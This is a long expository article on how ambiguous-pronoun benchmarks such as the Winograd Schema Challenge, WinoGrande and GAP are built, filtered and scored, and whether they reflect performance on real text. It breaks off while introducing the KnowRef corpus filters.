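# Do Hand-Written Benchmarks Measure Performance on Real Text? Ambiguous Pronouns and the Problem of Rare Cases

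## What is an ambiguous pronoun, and how are systems tested on one?

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, have used it since the 1960s to test whether a program can follow what a text means. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, illustrate the task with a short news item about Victoria Chen, the chief financial officer of a bank. The item later refers to Chen as "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". Readers link these expressions without noticing, but a program has to find them and sort them into groups, one for each person or thing.

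Practical systems such as machine translation depend on resolving pronouns correctly. Spanish often drops the pronoun, so a program translating into English must work out who is speaking in order to choose between "he says" and "she says". Jurafsky and Martin cite an *El País* article about a female professor whom machine translation called "he".

A pronoun's antecedent is the expression it stands for. The antecedent usually comes before the pronoun, but it can come after, as "Dorothy" does in "Even before she saw it, Dorothy had been thinking about the Emerald City."

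### The cues that settle a pronoun, and where they run out

In "Maryam has a theorem. It is exciting", "it" must refer to the theorem, because English does not use "it" for a woman. If "She" replaces "It", the antecedent becomes Maryam. Number also rules out candidates, since "she" cannot normally refer to "the chefs". Grammar requires "herself" to refer to Janet in "Janet bought herself a bottle of fish sauce", and "her" to refer to somebody else in "Janet bought her a bottle of fish sauce".

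Other cues make one reading more likely but don't settle it. Readers favour things mentioned recently and the subject of the previous sentence. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, Billy Bones goes to a bar with Jim Hawkins, and the next sentence is "He called for a glass of rum." Most readers take "he" to be Bones, but if the two names are swapped, they take it to be Hawkins. In 1978 the linguist Jerry Hobbs showed that simple rules can resolve many of the pronouns in ordinary text, as Porada recounts in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025). The rules rely on little more than the distance between pronoun and candidate, measured through the structure of the sentence. Hobbs also noted that many other cases need knowledge of the world.

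A pronoun is ambiguous if its gender, number and grammar leave two or more possible antecedents, even if readers agree on which one is meant. The "he" in the bar is ambiguous by this definition, though few readers would hesitate over it.

### A trophy and a curling team

The best-known ambiguous pronoun in the field comes from an invented sentence. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) asks what is too big in this sentence: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Grammar allows "it" to refer to either the trophy or the suitcase, since both are single objects. Weaker cues conflict, because the suitcase is nearer to the pronoun but the trophy is the subject. People answer "the trophy" at once, presumably because they know that a thing fails to fit when it is too large or its container is too small.

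If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. Together, the two versions make a Winograd schema, a pair of hand-written sentences that differ in a word or two that changes which noun the pronoun refers to. A program that always picks the nearest noun, or always picks the subject, will get one version right and the other wrong. If the examiners choose one version of each pair at random, such a program will average 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve from word associations alone, and they called the result "Google-proof".

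A second example, which opens *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018), comes from Wikipedia and was not written as a test. It reports that the curler Fujisawa joined Mari Motohashi's team in May as its captain, "moving back from Karuizawa to Kitami where she had spent her junior days." Both candidates for "she" are women, so gender and number do not help, and the grammar permits either. The best clue is "moving back", which favours Fujisawa because the person who returns to a town is likely to have lived there before.

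This sentence has no twin, and Fujisawa is both its subject and the correct answer. A program that always picks the subject would therefore give the same answer as one that understood what moving back involves, whereas the trophy pair would separate the two programs. But the curling sentence contains place names, a sporting career and a long trailing clause, as real prose often does, while the trophy sentence contains only what the puzzle needs.

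### Where test items come from

The trophy sentence is a constructed example, one that a person wrote, or was asked to write, to test something. The Fujisawa sentence is an attested example, one found in text that was not produced for research. Attested examples get into benchmarks in two ways, so test items come from three sources in all.

Constructed examples let the author decide what each item tests. General corpora are collections of real text that annotators have marked up throughout, so each phenomenon appears as often as it does in that text. The most widely used is OntoNotes, whose English part contains roughly a million words of news, magazines, broadcasts, conversation and web pages. Researchers build mined test sets by using patterns and filters to find real examples of a single phenomenon in a large body of text. The Fujisawa sentence comes from one of these, the GAP set, which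 Webster and colleagues drew from Wikipedia.

Researchers run these tests on two kinds of system. The first, a supervised resolver, learns from text in which people have marked the coreference, very often OntoNotes itself. In a common design, the resolver takes each expression and assigns a probability to every earlier expression and to the possibility that there is no antecedent. It then links the expression to the most likely antecedent, or leaves it unlinked if "no antecedent" is the most likely option. The second is a general language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers give it a passage and a question, such as who "she" refers to, sometimes after a few solved examples.

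The two tasks differ in both method and difficulty. A Winograd schema supplies the pronoun and both candidates, but a resolver working through a news article has to find the candidates itself, and it can fail on an easy pronoun because it never identified the right name as a candidate.

### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right. It suits schemas, where every item has two possible answers and the system must give one.

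Where a system has to find the links itself, researchers usually report F1, which combines two figures. Precision is the share of the system's proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of the true links that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a text contains 100 true links, and a system proposes 60, of which 48 are correct. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 48%, and its F1 is 60%. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower figure, so a system cannot get a high F1 by linking only the pronouns it can resolve with high confidence. For whole documents, the usual score is the average of three F1 scores, one each for links, mentions and entities. An accuracy of 60% on schemas is not equivalent to an F1 of 60% on a corpus, because the accuracy is a little above the 50% expected from guessing, while F1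 has no such fixed baseline.

A score also needs a stated target population, which is the whole range of cases, with their real frequencies, that the score is meant to describe. For someone extracting facts from Wikipedia biographies, it might be every pronoun in those biographies, including the easy ones. A test of only hard pronouns could show which of two systems handles hard pronouns better, but still give a badly wrong idea of how many errors either would make across the biographies.

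Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Porada takes the wider framework of measurement validity from the quantitative social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly. The ability to resolve coreference can't be observed directly either, so researchers infer it from a system's answers. A test can match its target population exactly and still have poor construct validity if systems can get the right answers in ways that have little to do with the ability being tested.

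### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque and colleagues proposed the most famous test of ambiguous pronouns as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. They objected that the Turing test rewards deception and evasion, and that judges who read the same transcript may disagree. They wanted questions that any native speaker could answer easily and that needed no expert to grade. They modeled these questions on a sentence from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Levesque and colleagues argued that only background knowledge could produce this switch, and that using such knowledge is what people informally call thinking.

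The public collection grew to 285 sentences, each of them half of a schema. Many researchers report results on the first 273, known as WSC273, so that their scores stay comparable with earlier ones.

Nuance Communications sponsored a contest with a $25,000 prize for a program that came close to human performance. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz set out two rounds. The first would use ambiguous pronouns taken mostly from books and news, sometimes with light editing, and only the second would use schemas. Their main reason was that good schemas are hard to write and they expected to hold the contest regularly. They also conceded that schemas are "fabricated", and that people might see little connection between schemas and the language that programs have to handle in real use.

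The only competition run under the name of the Winograd Schema Challenge took place in July 2016. Four teams entered six programs, and each program faced 60 pronouns in the first round. The pass mark was 90%. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports scores from 32% to 58%, the highest after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the input files. People had found the material easy. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) report that they tried a larger pool of problems on 21 participants, and 91% of the answers matched the intended ones. Since no program qualified, the organisers never held the second round, and no program had to answer a schema.

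Scores on the schemas themselves rose quickly after that, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. In 2018 a rule-based program reached 57.1% on WSC273, the first result above chance on the whole set. In May 2019 a language model with extra training on pronoun problems reached 72.5%, and by November another had reached 90.1% after training on a large collection of similar sentences written by crowd workers. GPT-3, a general language model with no special training for the task, scored 88.3% the following year. People had scored about 92% on 143 of the schemas.

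Davis and Morgenstern, two of the 2012 paper's three authors, were also among those who declared the challenge defeated. They concluded that it was easy for people and easy to grade, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Some of the schemas had flaws, but their deeper objection was to the designers' assumption that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow problem without advancing machine understanding.

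Kocijan and colleagues also saw little evidence that the language models of their day could reason consistently with common sense. Later models are far more capable, but the objection to the designers' assumption does not depend on that judgement. A high score on schemas is good evidence that a system can resolve pronouns in schemas, but any broader conclusion needs a separate argument.

### Two complaints about the available tests

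One such conclusion is that a system that does well on schemas will also do well on the ambiguous pronouns in real text. Webster and colleagues doubted that the existing tests could support it. They first objected that the sets devoted to ambiguous pronouns were small and entirely hand-written, and that sentences written this way "do not necessarily reflect" the difficulties that systems face in practice. They identified a gap in the evidence but did not show that schema scores are misleading.

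The second complaint was about general corpora, the obvious alternative. OntoNotes contains real text, but most of its coreference is easy. For example, when a name recurs in an article, a program can link the mentions by matching the letters. Webster and colleagues wrote that these simple cases greatly outnumber the ambiguous pronouns and so obscure how well systems handle the pronouns.

The hard pronouns in a general corpus are real, but they have little effect on the total score. Researchers can instead write a few hundred hard examples so that these pronouns count, but the results may be sentences nobody else would ever write. GAP was an attempt to avoid both problems by collecting hard pronouns from real text, though a collection made this way no longer shows how often such pronouns occur.

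## What does writing examples by hand control, and what does it distort?

The main advantage of inventing a test sentence is that the writer can produce a second version with only one thing changed. A program that always picks the subject will get one of the two trophy sentences wrong, and so will a program that relies on anything else the two versions share, such as which noun is more common in English. The writer does not have to guess in advance which cue a program uses. Kocijan and colleagues give this as the reason for testing programs on halves of schemas rather than on any sentence with an ambiguous pronoun.

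Levesque and colleagues cite findings that an ambiguous pronoun in ordinary text refers to the subject of the preceding sentence more often than to its object. A program that always chose the subject would therefore beat guessing without understanding anything, and it might do better still by learning a particular novelist's habits. The researchers argue that a designer who writes the examples by hand can prevent these methods from working.

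But pairing doesn't protect against clues in the changed word itself, because those clues change along with the word. One example is "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", where the alternative word is "slow". A program that uses only which words tend to occur together would choose the racecar for "fast" and the bus for "slow". It would get both right without considering which vehicle passed the other. Schemas therefore need further rules about which words a writer may use.

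### The rules, and how attempts break them

Kocijan and colleagues list six conditions for a schema:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Read naturally, the pronoun has a different antecedent in each.
4. Nobody can find the answer just by asking which noun the changed word could sensibly describe.
5. Nobody can find it by counting how often the words occur together.
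6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand, ideally so easy that readers don't notice the ambiguity.

Anyone can check the first two by looking, but the others take judgement. How often words occur together depends on the collection of text. The designers had suggested using Google to settle the matter, but it gives different users different results. Kocijan and colleagues also knew of no experiment testing whether readers overlook the ambiguity.

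In *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas*, Davis collects attempts that looked promising but broke a rule. A few are deliberate warnings, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", which fails because pills cannot be pregnant. Most are near misses. "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]" fails because "foolish mistakes" is a stock phrase. Another attempt begins with scientists studying three species of deep-water fish and continues "They were not known until a couple of years ago", where "they" must be the fish. Davis could not find a replacement for "known" that would make "they" refer to the scientists and could also describe a species.

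The published collection for a while included a faulty schema in which somebody takes a flower pot out to the garage, and "It is full of [dirt/tools]." Several readers found the "tools" version confusing, because a garage full of tools is not that much more plausible than a flower pot full of tools.

The last two rules are hard to satisfy together. A strong link between a word and a noun makes a sentence easy to read, but it also gives the answer away. If the writer weakens the link, readers may hesitate. English also restricts what a pronoun can refer to. If a speaker says that the trophy won't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is an awkward shape "and it is ...", listeners will not take "it" to be the suitcase, even though no other reading makes sense.

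Davis wrote most of the original schemas in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and producing about three an hour. An early version of the online list, *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, credits Davis with 90 of its first 114 items. A test with one main author is likely to reflect the situations that occur to that author. Kocijan and colleagues, Davis among them, admit that only one schema deals with what people know about other people's beliefs, and that the set has almost nothing on crafts or farming.

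The slow pace also kept the set small. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) calculated that if ten programs guess at random on the 273 sentences of WSC273, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is more than one in three. Kocijan and colleagues replied that the test was meant to separate people, who score about 95%, from the programs of 2011, which scored about 50%, and that 100 items are plenty for that. Both are right, because a set this small can show that a program is far below human performance but can't reliably rank two programs a few points apart.

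### Students and paid crowds

To get more items, Rahman and Ng (2012) turned to less expert writers. For *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, they asked 30 undergraduates to write sentence pairs, and another student checked each one. The paper reports 941 acceptable pairs, while the download page, *Definite Pronoun Resolution Dataset*, lists 943, or 1,886 sentences. The topics include real events, Batman films and imaginary situations.

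The students worked under looser rules. The two sentences in a pair had to match only as far as the connecting word, such as "because". In some pairs even the connecting word changes, as in "Keith fired Blaine but he did not regret" and "Keith fired Blaine although he is diligent." A program that always picks the subject will still get one of these wrong. But if a program gets both right, nobody can tell whether it responded to "although", to "diligent" or to something else in the second half. Rahman and Ng also did not require the answer to depend on background knowledge missing from the sentence. Their set includes a sentence about lions eating zebras "because they are predators", which a program can solve by linking predators with lions.

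For *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 40 cents for each pair of sentences they wrote. Workers had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which made their topics more varied. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with the other sentence in its pair. Some pairs described two people of the same gender, and others described two physical objects. A blank replaced the pronoun, and the task was to choose which of the two candidates filled it.

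This produced 77,000 items. Three other workers then judged each one. An item passed if most of them chose the intended answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the words around the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 items, or 68%, passed.

### How the WinoGrande filter works

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that people who write many items fall into patterns without noticing, and that nobody can see these patterns by reading one item at a time. They therefore ran the surviving items through a program they called AFLite:

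1. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 6,000 of the items and then discarded those items.
2. They used the trained model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. They chose 10,000 items at random and fitted a linear classifier, a very simple program that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of those numbers. The classifier then predicted the answers to all the other items. They did this 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
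4. They scored each item by the share of these predictions that were right, counting only classifiers that had not trained on that item.
5. They deleted the items with the highest scores, up to 500 in a round, provided that the score was at least 75%.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 until a round deleted fewer than 500 items or fewer than 10,000 were left.

A weighted sum is too simple to work out who did what to whom. If it keeps predicting an item correctly, the embedding must already contain a strong hint about the answer. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting (or dull). "Loves" is positive and "ignores" is negative, so matching the adjective to the verb with the same sentiment solves both versions. In a pair that was kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less (or more) time to get ready for school.

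The filter left 12,282 items. To check its effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the embeddings of items whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second. Filtering reduced the gap between the two groups, measured as KL divergence, from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting items at random hardly changed it.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test items after training on about 41,000 other items, while people scored 94.0%. Another specially trained model had reached about 91% by 2021, and GPT-4, a general model from 2023, scored 87.5% after seeing a few solved examples.

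The filter's embeddings come from a model already trained on the task, so an item may score highly because it contains a giveaway or because RoBERTa can solve it without one, and the filter deletes both kinds. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) also object that items chosen to be hard for one model may not be hard for earlier or later ones. The 79.1% is therefore partly a product of the selection, and is a poor measure of how hard the workers' sentences were to begin with.

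The other drawback is that the filter judges each sentence separately, and often deletes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered items have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure looks right, because Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to Square One* that only 568 of the 1,267 validation items (a portion kept for checking models) had a twin, which leaves 55% without one. The filter was meant to remove shortcuts that the pairs had missed, but it broke up many of the pairs and so removed their protection against all the other shortcuts. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole validation set but only 71.5% on the paired items, which implies about 84% on the unpaired items.

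The quality of the items also suffered. Kocijan and colleagues quote a filtered item in which a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the [blank] "were square", so the word "square" gives away the answer. They found it hard to make sense of another item, in which two men choose a knife over a gun for a duel because it "could partially injure them".

### Associations and swapped names

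Several groups have tested what programs use to answer such items. Trichelair and colleagues first looked for word association in WSC273. They showed three people only the two candidates and the clause containing the pronoun, such as "get it repaired". A sentence counted as associative if all three saw a strong link to one candidate and none to the other. Of the 273 sentences, 37 (13.5%) were associative, even though the rules forbid such sentences.

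The language models tested, from 2018 and 2019, did far better on the associative sentences than on the others. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, got 91.9% of the associative sentences right and 65.7% of the rest. But there are few associative sentences, because the expert writers kept most of the obvious giveaways out, so excluding them lowers GPT-2's overall score only from 69.2% to 65.7%.

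The same researchers also swapped the two candidates wherever the sentence still made sense. In one schema, Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open". If the names are swapped, the right answer changes from Emma to Janie, and a program that relies on the situation described should change its answer too. Three native speakers agreed that 131 sentences allowed such a swap.

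When the two names were swapped in these sentences, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, a difference of eight sentences, which could be partly luck. GPT-2 also changed its answer in only 63% of cases, which is harder to attribute to luck. In the rest, it chose the same name even though the two people had exchanged roles. A combination of 14 smaller language models changed its answer only 44% of the time, and its accuracy fell almost to chance after the swap.

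### Scoring the two halves together

The usual scoring gives a program one mark for each sentence it gets right, so a program that gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair still gets half the marks. Elazar and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande and gave credit only when both answers in a pair were right, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

They also deleted parts of the sentence so that no reader could work out the answer. One version removed both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had the two candidates to choose between, but not the situation that connects them, so it should have been guessing on items without giveaways.

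| What the model received | WSC273, single sentences | WSC273, both halves right | WinoGrande, single sentences | WinoGrande, both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The two halves of a schema have opposite answers, so a program that gets exactly one right must have chosen the same candidate both times. The WSC273 figures in the top row imply that RoBERTa got both halves right in 108 of 136 pairs and one right in the other 28. Its accuracy was nearly 90%, but in every pair it failed, about one in five, it gave the same answer whichever crucial word was there. In the WinoGrande pairs, it got both halves right in 166 of 284, one in 74 and neither in 44.

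With the candidates deleted, the model still did better than chance on the expert schemas, and by a smaller margin on WinoGrande. So the expert schemas contained more clues than the annotators who looked for associations had found, and AFLite had removed some clues of this kind from WinoGrande. Memorization is another possible explanation. Elazar and colleagues suspected that the trophy sentence appeared many times in RoBERTa's training text from the web, and that the model could answer it from a fragment.

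Elazar and colleagues then tested models with no training on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between the twins, and asked which of the two words belonged there. On WinoGrande, no model got both twins right more often than guessing would. They concluded that popular language models perform randomly when tested this way. That is too general, because two of the six models scored 48% and 58% on the expert schemas, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They trusted the WinoGrande result more because that set has fewer giveaways, but conceded that its odd sentences might have lowered the scores. One of its training items reads, "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property." A model's failure on a sentence like that may be due to the wording rather than its grasp of materials.

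### Sentences the model has already read

Levesque and colleagues called their schemas Google-proof on the assumption that nobody had posted the answers online. That assumption was hard to maintain once the schemas became famous. Emami and colleagues searched the text used to train two models for sentences similar to the test items. Each match had to contain both of an item's main predicates, in the same order and within ten words of each other. For the man who couldn't lift his son, the predicates were "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy". They then scored how closely each match resembled the item.

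BERT, a 2018 language model given extra training on the students' sentences, got 79.2% of the overlapping WSC273 items right and 69.5% of the rest. RoBERTa got 91.7% and 85.7%. Both models also scored two to five points higher on the overlapping items in the students' set and in WinoGrande.

The groups are small, though, with 53 overlapping items for BERT and only 21 non-overlapping ones for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's extra training used a set that, according to Kocijan and colleagues, shares much of its material with WSC273, which probably explains why nearly all the items overlapped. Situations that appear often in print may also be easier for other reasons.

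Near-identical copies of test sentences in the training data did not clearly help the models. On WSC273, RoBERTa did 2.6 points worse on items with the closest matches than on the others. BERT did much better on the items with its closest matches, but there were only six. Emami and colleagues suggest that a copy of a schema is as ambiguous as the original, so reading "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" again does not reveal who was heavy. A sentence in which Tom couldn't lift Melissa "because she was so heavy" is more informative, because "she" can only refer to Melissa. On this account, the models gained more from similar situations described elsewhere than from memorising the test. Whether that counts as cheating is debatable, since people also learn from earlier cases.

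### Rewording the question

In *WINOWHAT*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the WinoGrande validation items so that the blank came at the end. Five language models proposed new versions, and the researchers picked the best one for each item, editing 433 by hand. They discarded 82 of the 1,267 items because the originals broke the rules for schemas or contained errors, and left out 22 more that one annotator doubted. In a sample of 100 rewordings, all three annotators accepted 85.

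Every model did worse on the new versions. Meta's largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and Google's mid-sized Gemma 2 model fell from 74% to 68%. On a sample of 100 original Winograd schemas, the same Llama model fell from 88% to 66%. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the size of the drop matters more than the scores themselves.

The experiment changed both the wording and the scoring, so the drop does not establish that the models had learned the wording and not the situation. For the original items, Gevers and colleagues put each candidate in the blank and added up the log-probabilities the model gave to the words after it. In the reworded items nothing follows the blank, so they added up the log-probabilities of the candidate's own words, which puts long or unusual nouns at a new disadvantage. They suggest that this change in scoring could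 explain the drop. Scoring clearly matters a great deal on this benchmark. They measured 66% for the largest Gemma 2 model on the original items, while quoting a published score of 83.7% for the same model.

They had more success ruling out memorisation. They found only 22 of the validation items in the training text of the first Llama models, all quoted in academic papers, and these models did not do significantly better on those items. The training text of the Pythia models contained none of the items, yet the largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52%. However, Gevers and colleagues cite a count in which 58% of the original Winograd schemas appeared in one large collection of training text.

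### Artificial on purpose

Constructed examples still have uses. Levesque and colleagues knew that their field was moving towards real text, and chose to go against the trend. They were confident that the same difficulties arise in real text, and cited a sentence from Jane Austen's *Emma* as evidence. In it, Emma's mother died long ago and a governess had taken "her place", where "her" refers to the mother. They turned the sentence into a schema by trimming it and writing an alternative in which the governess had managed "her education", so that "her" referred to Emma. But they noted that the original sentence contains two other uses of "her" that need just as much inference and could not easily become schemas.

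That remark suggests that the method tends to leave out long, complicated sentences, because it is harder to write natural twins for them. Schemas average 19 words, according to Sakaguchi and colleagues, while the pronoun problems that the challenge's organisers took from books and news average almost 40. Short sentences aren't necessarily invented, though, since a set of sentences from the web also averages 19 words. Trichelair and colleagues add that schemas often consist of two clauses joined by a word such as "because", a pattern that programs can exploit.

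Real writing also has pronouns whose antecedent is never named, as in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home." Some sentences mislead even careful readers, and a test that requires easy sentences excludes them by design. Davis came across an article in which the novelist Jim Powell finds letters from George Meredith, a Victorian novelist, to "his great-great-grandmother". "His" referred to Powell, but Davis at first thought it referred to Meredith. Replacing "great-great-grandmother" with "friend" would have made a schema, but Davis rejected it because readers would misunderstand the original too easily.

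For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether anyone has ever written a test sentence outside a laboratory. Rahman and Ng's paper opens with Ed shouting at Tim either "because he crashed the car" or "because he was angry". They report that the best resolvers of 2012 did no better than guessing on such pairs. People immediately know who "he" is in each sentence, and a resolver that picks Ed both times isn't using the information about crashing or anger. The same reasoning supports Winogender and WinoBias, hand-written tests of gender bias that change a pronoun's gender to see whether the resolver's answer changes.

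The argument depends on people finding the item easy. If they hesitate too, as they might over the knife and the gun, a wrong answer may reflect an unclear sentence rather than a weakness in the program. This is why human scores should be reported with machine scores, and why it matters that people got 94% of WinoGrande right.

Showing that a failure exists takes much less evidence than estimating how often it occurs. A few clear pairs are enough to show that a program ignores a certain kind of clue, but estimating a rate requires knowing how common such cases are in the target population. Suppose a program gets 60% of schema-like pronouns right and 99% of all others, and assume, generously, that both figures hold in real text. If one pronoun in a hundred is schema-like, the program makes about 1.4 errors per hundred pronouns. If one in five is, it makes nearly nine. Its score on a set of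 schemas would be 60% in both cases, because the set's writers chose what to include.

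## How are test examples taken from real text, and how much does this change them?

Researchers build a mined test set by writing rules that describe the sentences they want and running those rules over more text than people could search by hand. People then label the sentences the rules find. Because the situations come from real text, they can include subjects that a schema writer might never think of, such as curling teams and horse farms. But every rule excludes some sentences, and researchers often balance or edit the ones that remain.

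### From Wikipedia to GAP

Webster and colleagues built GAP by searching English Wikipedia for a pronoun close to two names. They accepted three arrangements:

- **Name, name, pronoun.** Both names are in one sentence, and the pronoun follows in the same sentence or the next. The Fujisawa sentence is an example.
- **Name, pronoun, name.** One sentence mentions McFerran's horse farm, and the next reads, "After his death in 1885, John E. Green acquired the farm."
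- **Pronoun, name, name.** All three are in one sentence, as in "Judging that he is suitable to join the team, Butcher injects Hughie".

In the last two arrangements the pronoun had to come in an opening clause or phrase, where English allows it to refer to a name that appears later. Webster and colleagues accepted only forms of "he" and "she", excluding "himself" and "herself". They also allowed no "intruders", their term for other expressions that match the pronoun in gender, number and type and appear between it and the two names.

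These rules exclude every "it" and "they", and every person the text describes but doesn't name. GAP could not have included the sentences about the trophy or the city councilmen, even if they had appeared in Wikipedia.

The search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so Webster and colleagues sampled the feminine ones more heavily until the numbers were equal. The name, name, pronoun arrangement was seven times as common as the other two together, and they reduced this to about three times. They also took no more than three contexts of each gender from any article, and balanced contexts that mentioned the article's subject against contexts that didn't. They made the first and second names correct about equally often, so that order alone would not reveal the answer.

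Three workers labelled each of the selected contexts. All three agreed in 73% of cases and two of the three agreed in another 25%. The researchers discarded the 194 contexts on which all three differed. They then cut the set almost in half:

| Label the workers chose | Before the final filters | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 2,913 | 1,979 | 68% |
| Second name | 3,047 | 1,985 | 65% |
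| Neither name | 1,614 | 490 | 30% |
| Both names | 1,016 | 0 | 0% |
| Not sure | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| All contexts | 8,604 | 4,454 | 52% |

Webster and colleagues dropped the "both" contexts because they saw no ambiguity in them. Often the two names belonged to one person, such as a stage name and a married name, or to a soap-opera character and the actress who played her. More of these contexts were feminine than masculine, so the researchers removed masculine contexts to equalize the numbers again. They also removed faults the workers had noticed, such as lists and missing sentence breaks, and kept only one context per article for each form of the pronoun.

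These last steps removed a much larger proportion of the "neither" contexts than of the contexts with a named answer, so the "neither" share fell from 19% to 11%. A resolver working through a real article often has to decide that neither of the nearest names is right, and GAP now has fewer examples of this. A system that always picks one of the two names will therefore score higher on the finished set than on the contexts the search first found.

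### Equal numbers, unequal passages

GAP has as many feminine pronouns as masculine ones, but the passages around them differ. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, marked every personal name in the 2,000 test passages. The masculine passages had an average of 5.55 names, and the feminine ones had 6.30. The correct name was also further from the pronoun in the feminine passages. Its average position, counting names outwards from the pronoun, was 2.32, compared with 1.86 in the masculine passages.

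These differences affect scores even when a program has no bias. One that picks a name at random is right about 15% less often on the feminine passages, because it has more wrong names to choose from. Webster and colleagues had noticed that many of Wikipedia's feminine pronouns refer to characters in films and television. This may partly explain the extra names, since plot summaries tend to mention a lot of people.

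Deleting passages until the two groups matched on both counts would have removed more than 30% of the test set. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz instead gave the passages different weights. This removed the guessing program's gender gap, but most of the 16 resolvers they tested had nearly the same gap as before. The unequal passages had therefore distorted the measurement, but only slightly for good resolvers. Some passages that received a weight of zero were family trees and cast lists that the original filters had missed.

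### A clue that mining leaves in

Webster and colleagues also tested simple rules on GAP. In the normal version of the task, a rule chose among all the names it found in the passage. In an easier version, it chose between the two that the annotators had considered. The table gives F1 on the development set, the half of GAP that researchers may use while building a system.

| How the rule picks a name | All names | Two names |
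|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| Fewest words from the pronoun | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Most often mentioned | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| Nearest in the structure of the sentence | 59.7 | 66.7 |
| Same grammatical role as the pronoun | 65.2 | 69.2 |

Counting words or mentions is no better than guessing when there are only two names, so the filters and balancing removed those clues. Grammar still helps a great deal. The last rule in the table, parallelism, matches a subject pronoun to the nearest name that is also a subject, and a direct-object pronoun to the nearest name that is also a direct object. For any other pronoun, such as "his", it chooses the name closest in the sentence structure. In the Fujisawa sentence, "she" and Fujisawa are both subjects, so the rule finds the right answer.

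On the test set, the parallelism rule scored 66.9, and the off-the-shelf resolver that had done best in development scored 64.0. This was a poor result for the resolvers of 2018, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. The resolvers had learned from OntoNotes and often left a pronoun unlinked, which lowered their recall. The rule always picked a name, and it benefited from being tested only on pronouns that the search had selected. On the development set, the rule and the best resolver were only half a point apart. They gave opposite answers in just 325 of the 2,000 development contexts, so the resolver may have been relying on much the same clue.

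Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018), in *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus*, took the success of such rules as a sign that programs could do well on GAP without the knowledge it was meant to require. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. English writers tend to keep the same subject, and a resolver for Wikipedia articles should use that tendency. But a high score is then weak evidence that a system understands the events in the passage. Unlike schemas, GAP's sentences don't come in near-identical pairs that would expose a rule based on grammar.

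The hardest cases in GAP are also of several kinds. Webster and colleagues looked at 75 that all four of their resolvers got wrong. In 28, a reader had to work out what part each person played in the events, as in a schema. Another 20 depended on complicated grammar, 15 on who the passage was mainly about, and six on specialised knowledge, such as the rules of football. The last six were annotation mistakes or passages that could be read either way.

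### KnowRef and the removal of gender

Emami, Trichelair and colleagues wanted real sentences that were closer in form to schemas. They started from Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, and comments on the discussion site Reddit, which together came to about 100 million sentences. They then applied these filters:

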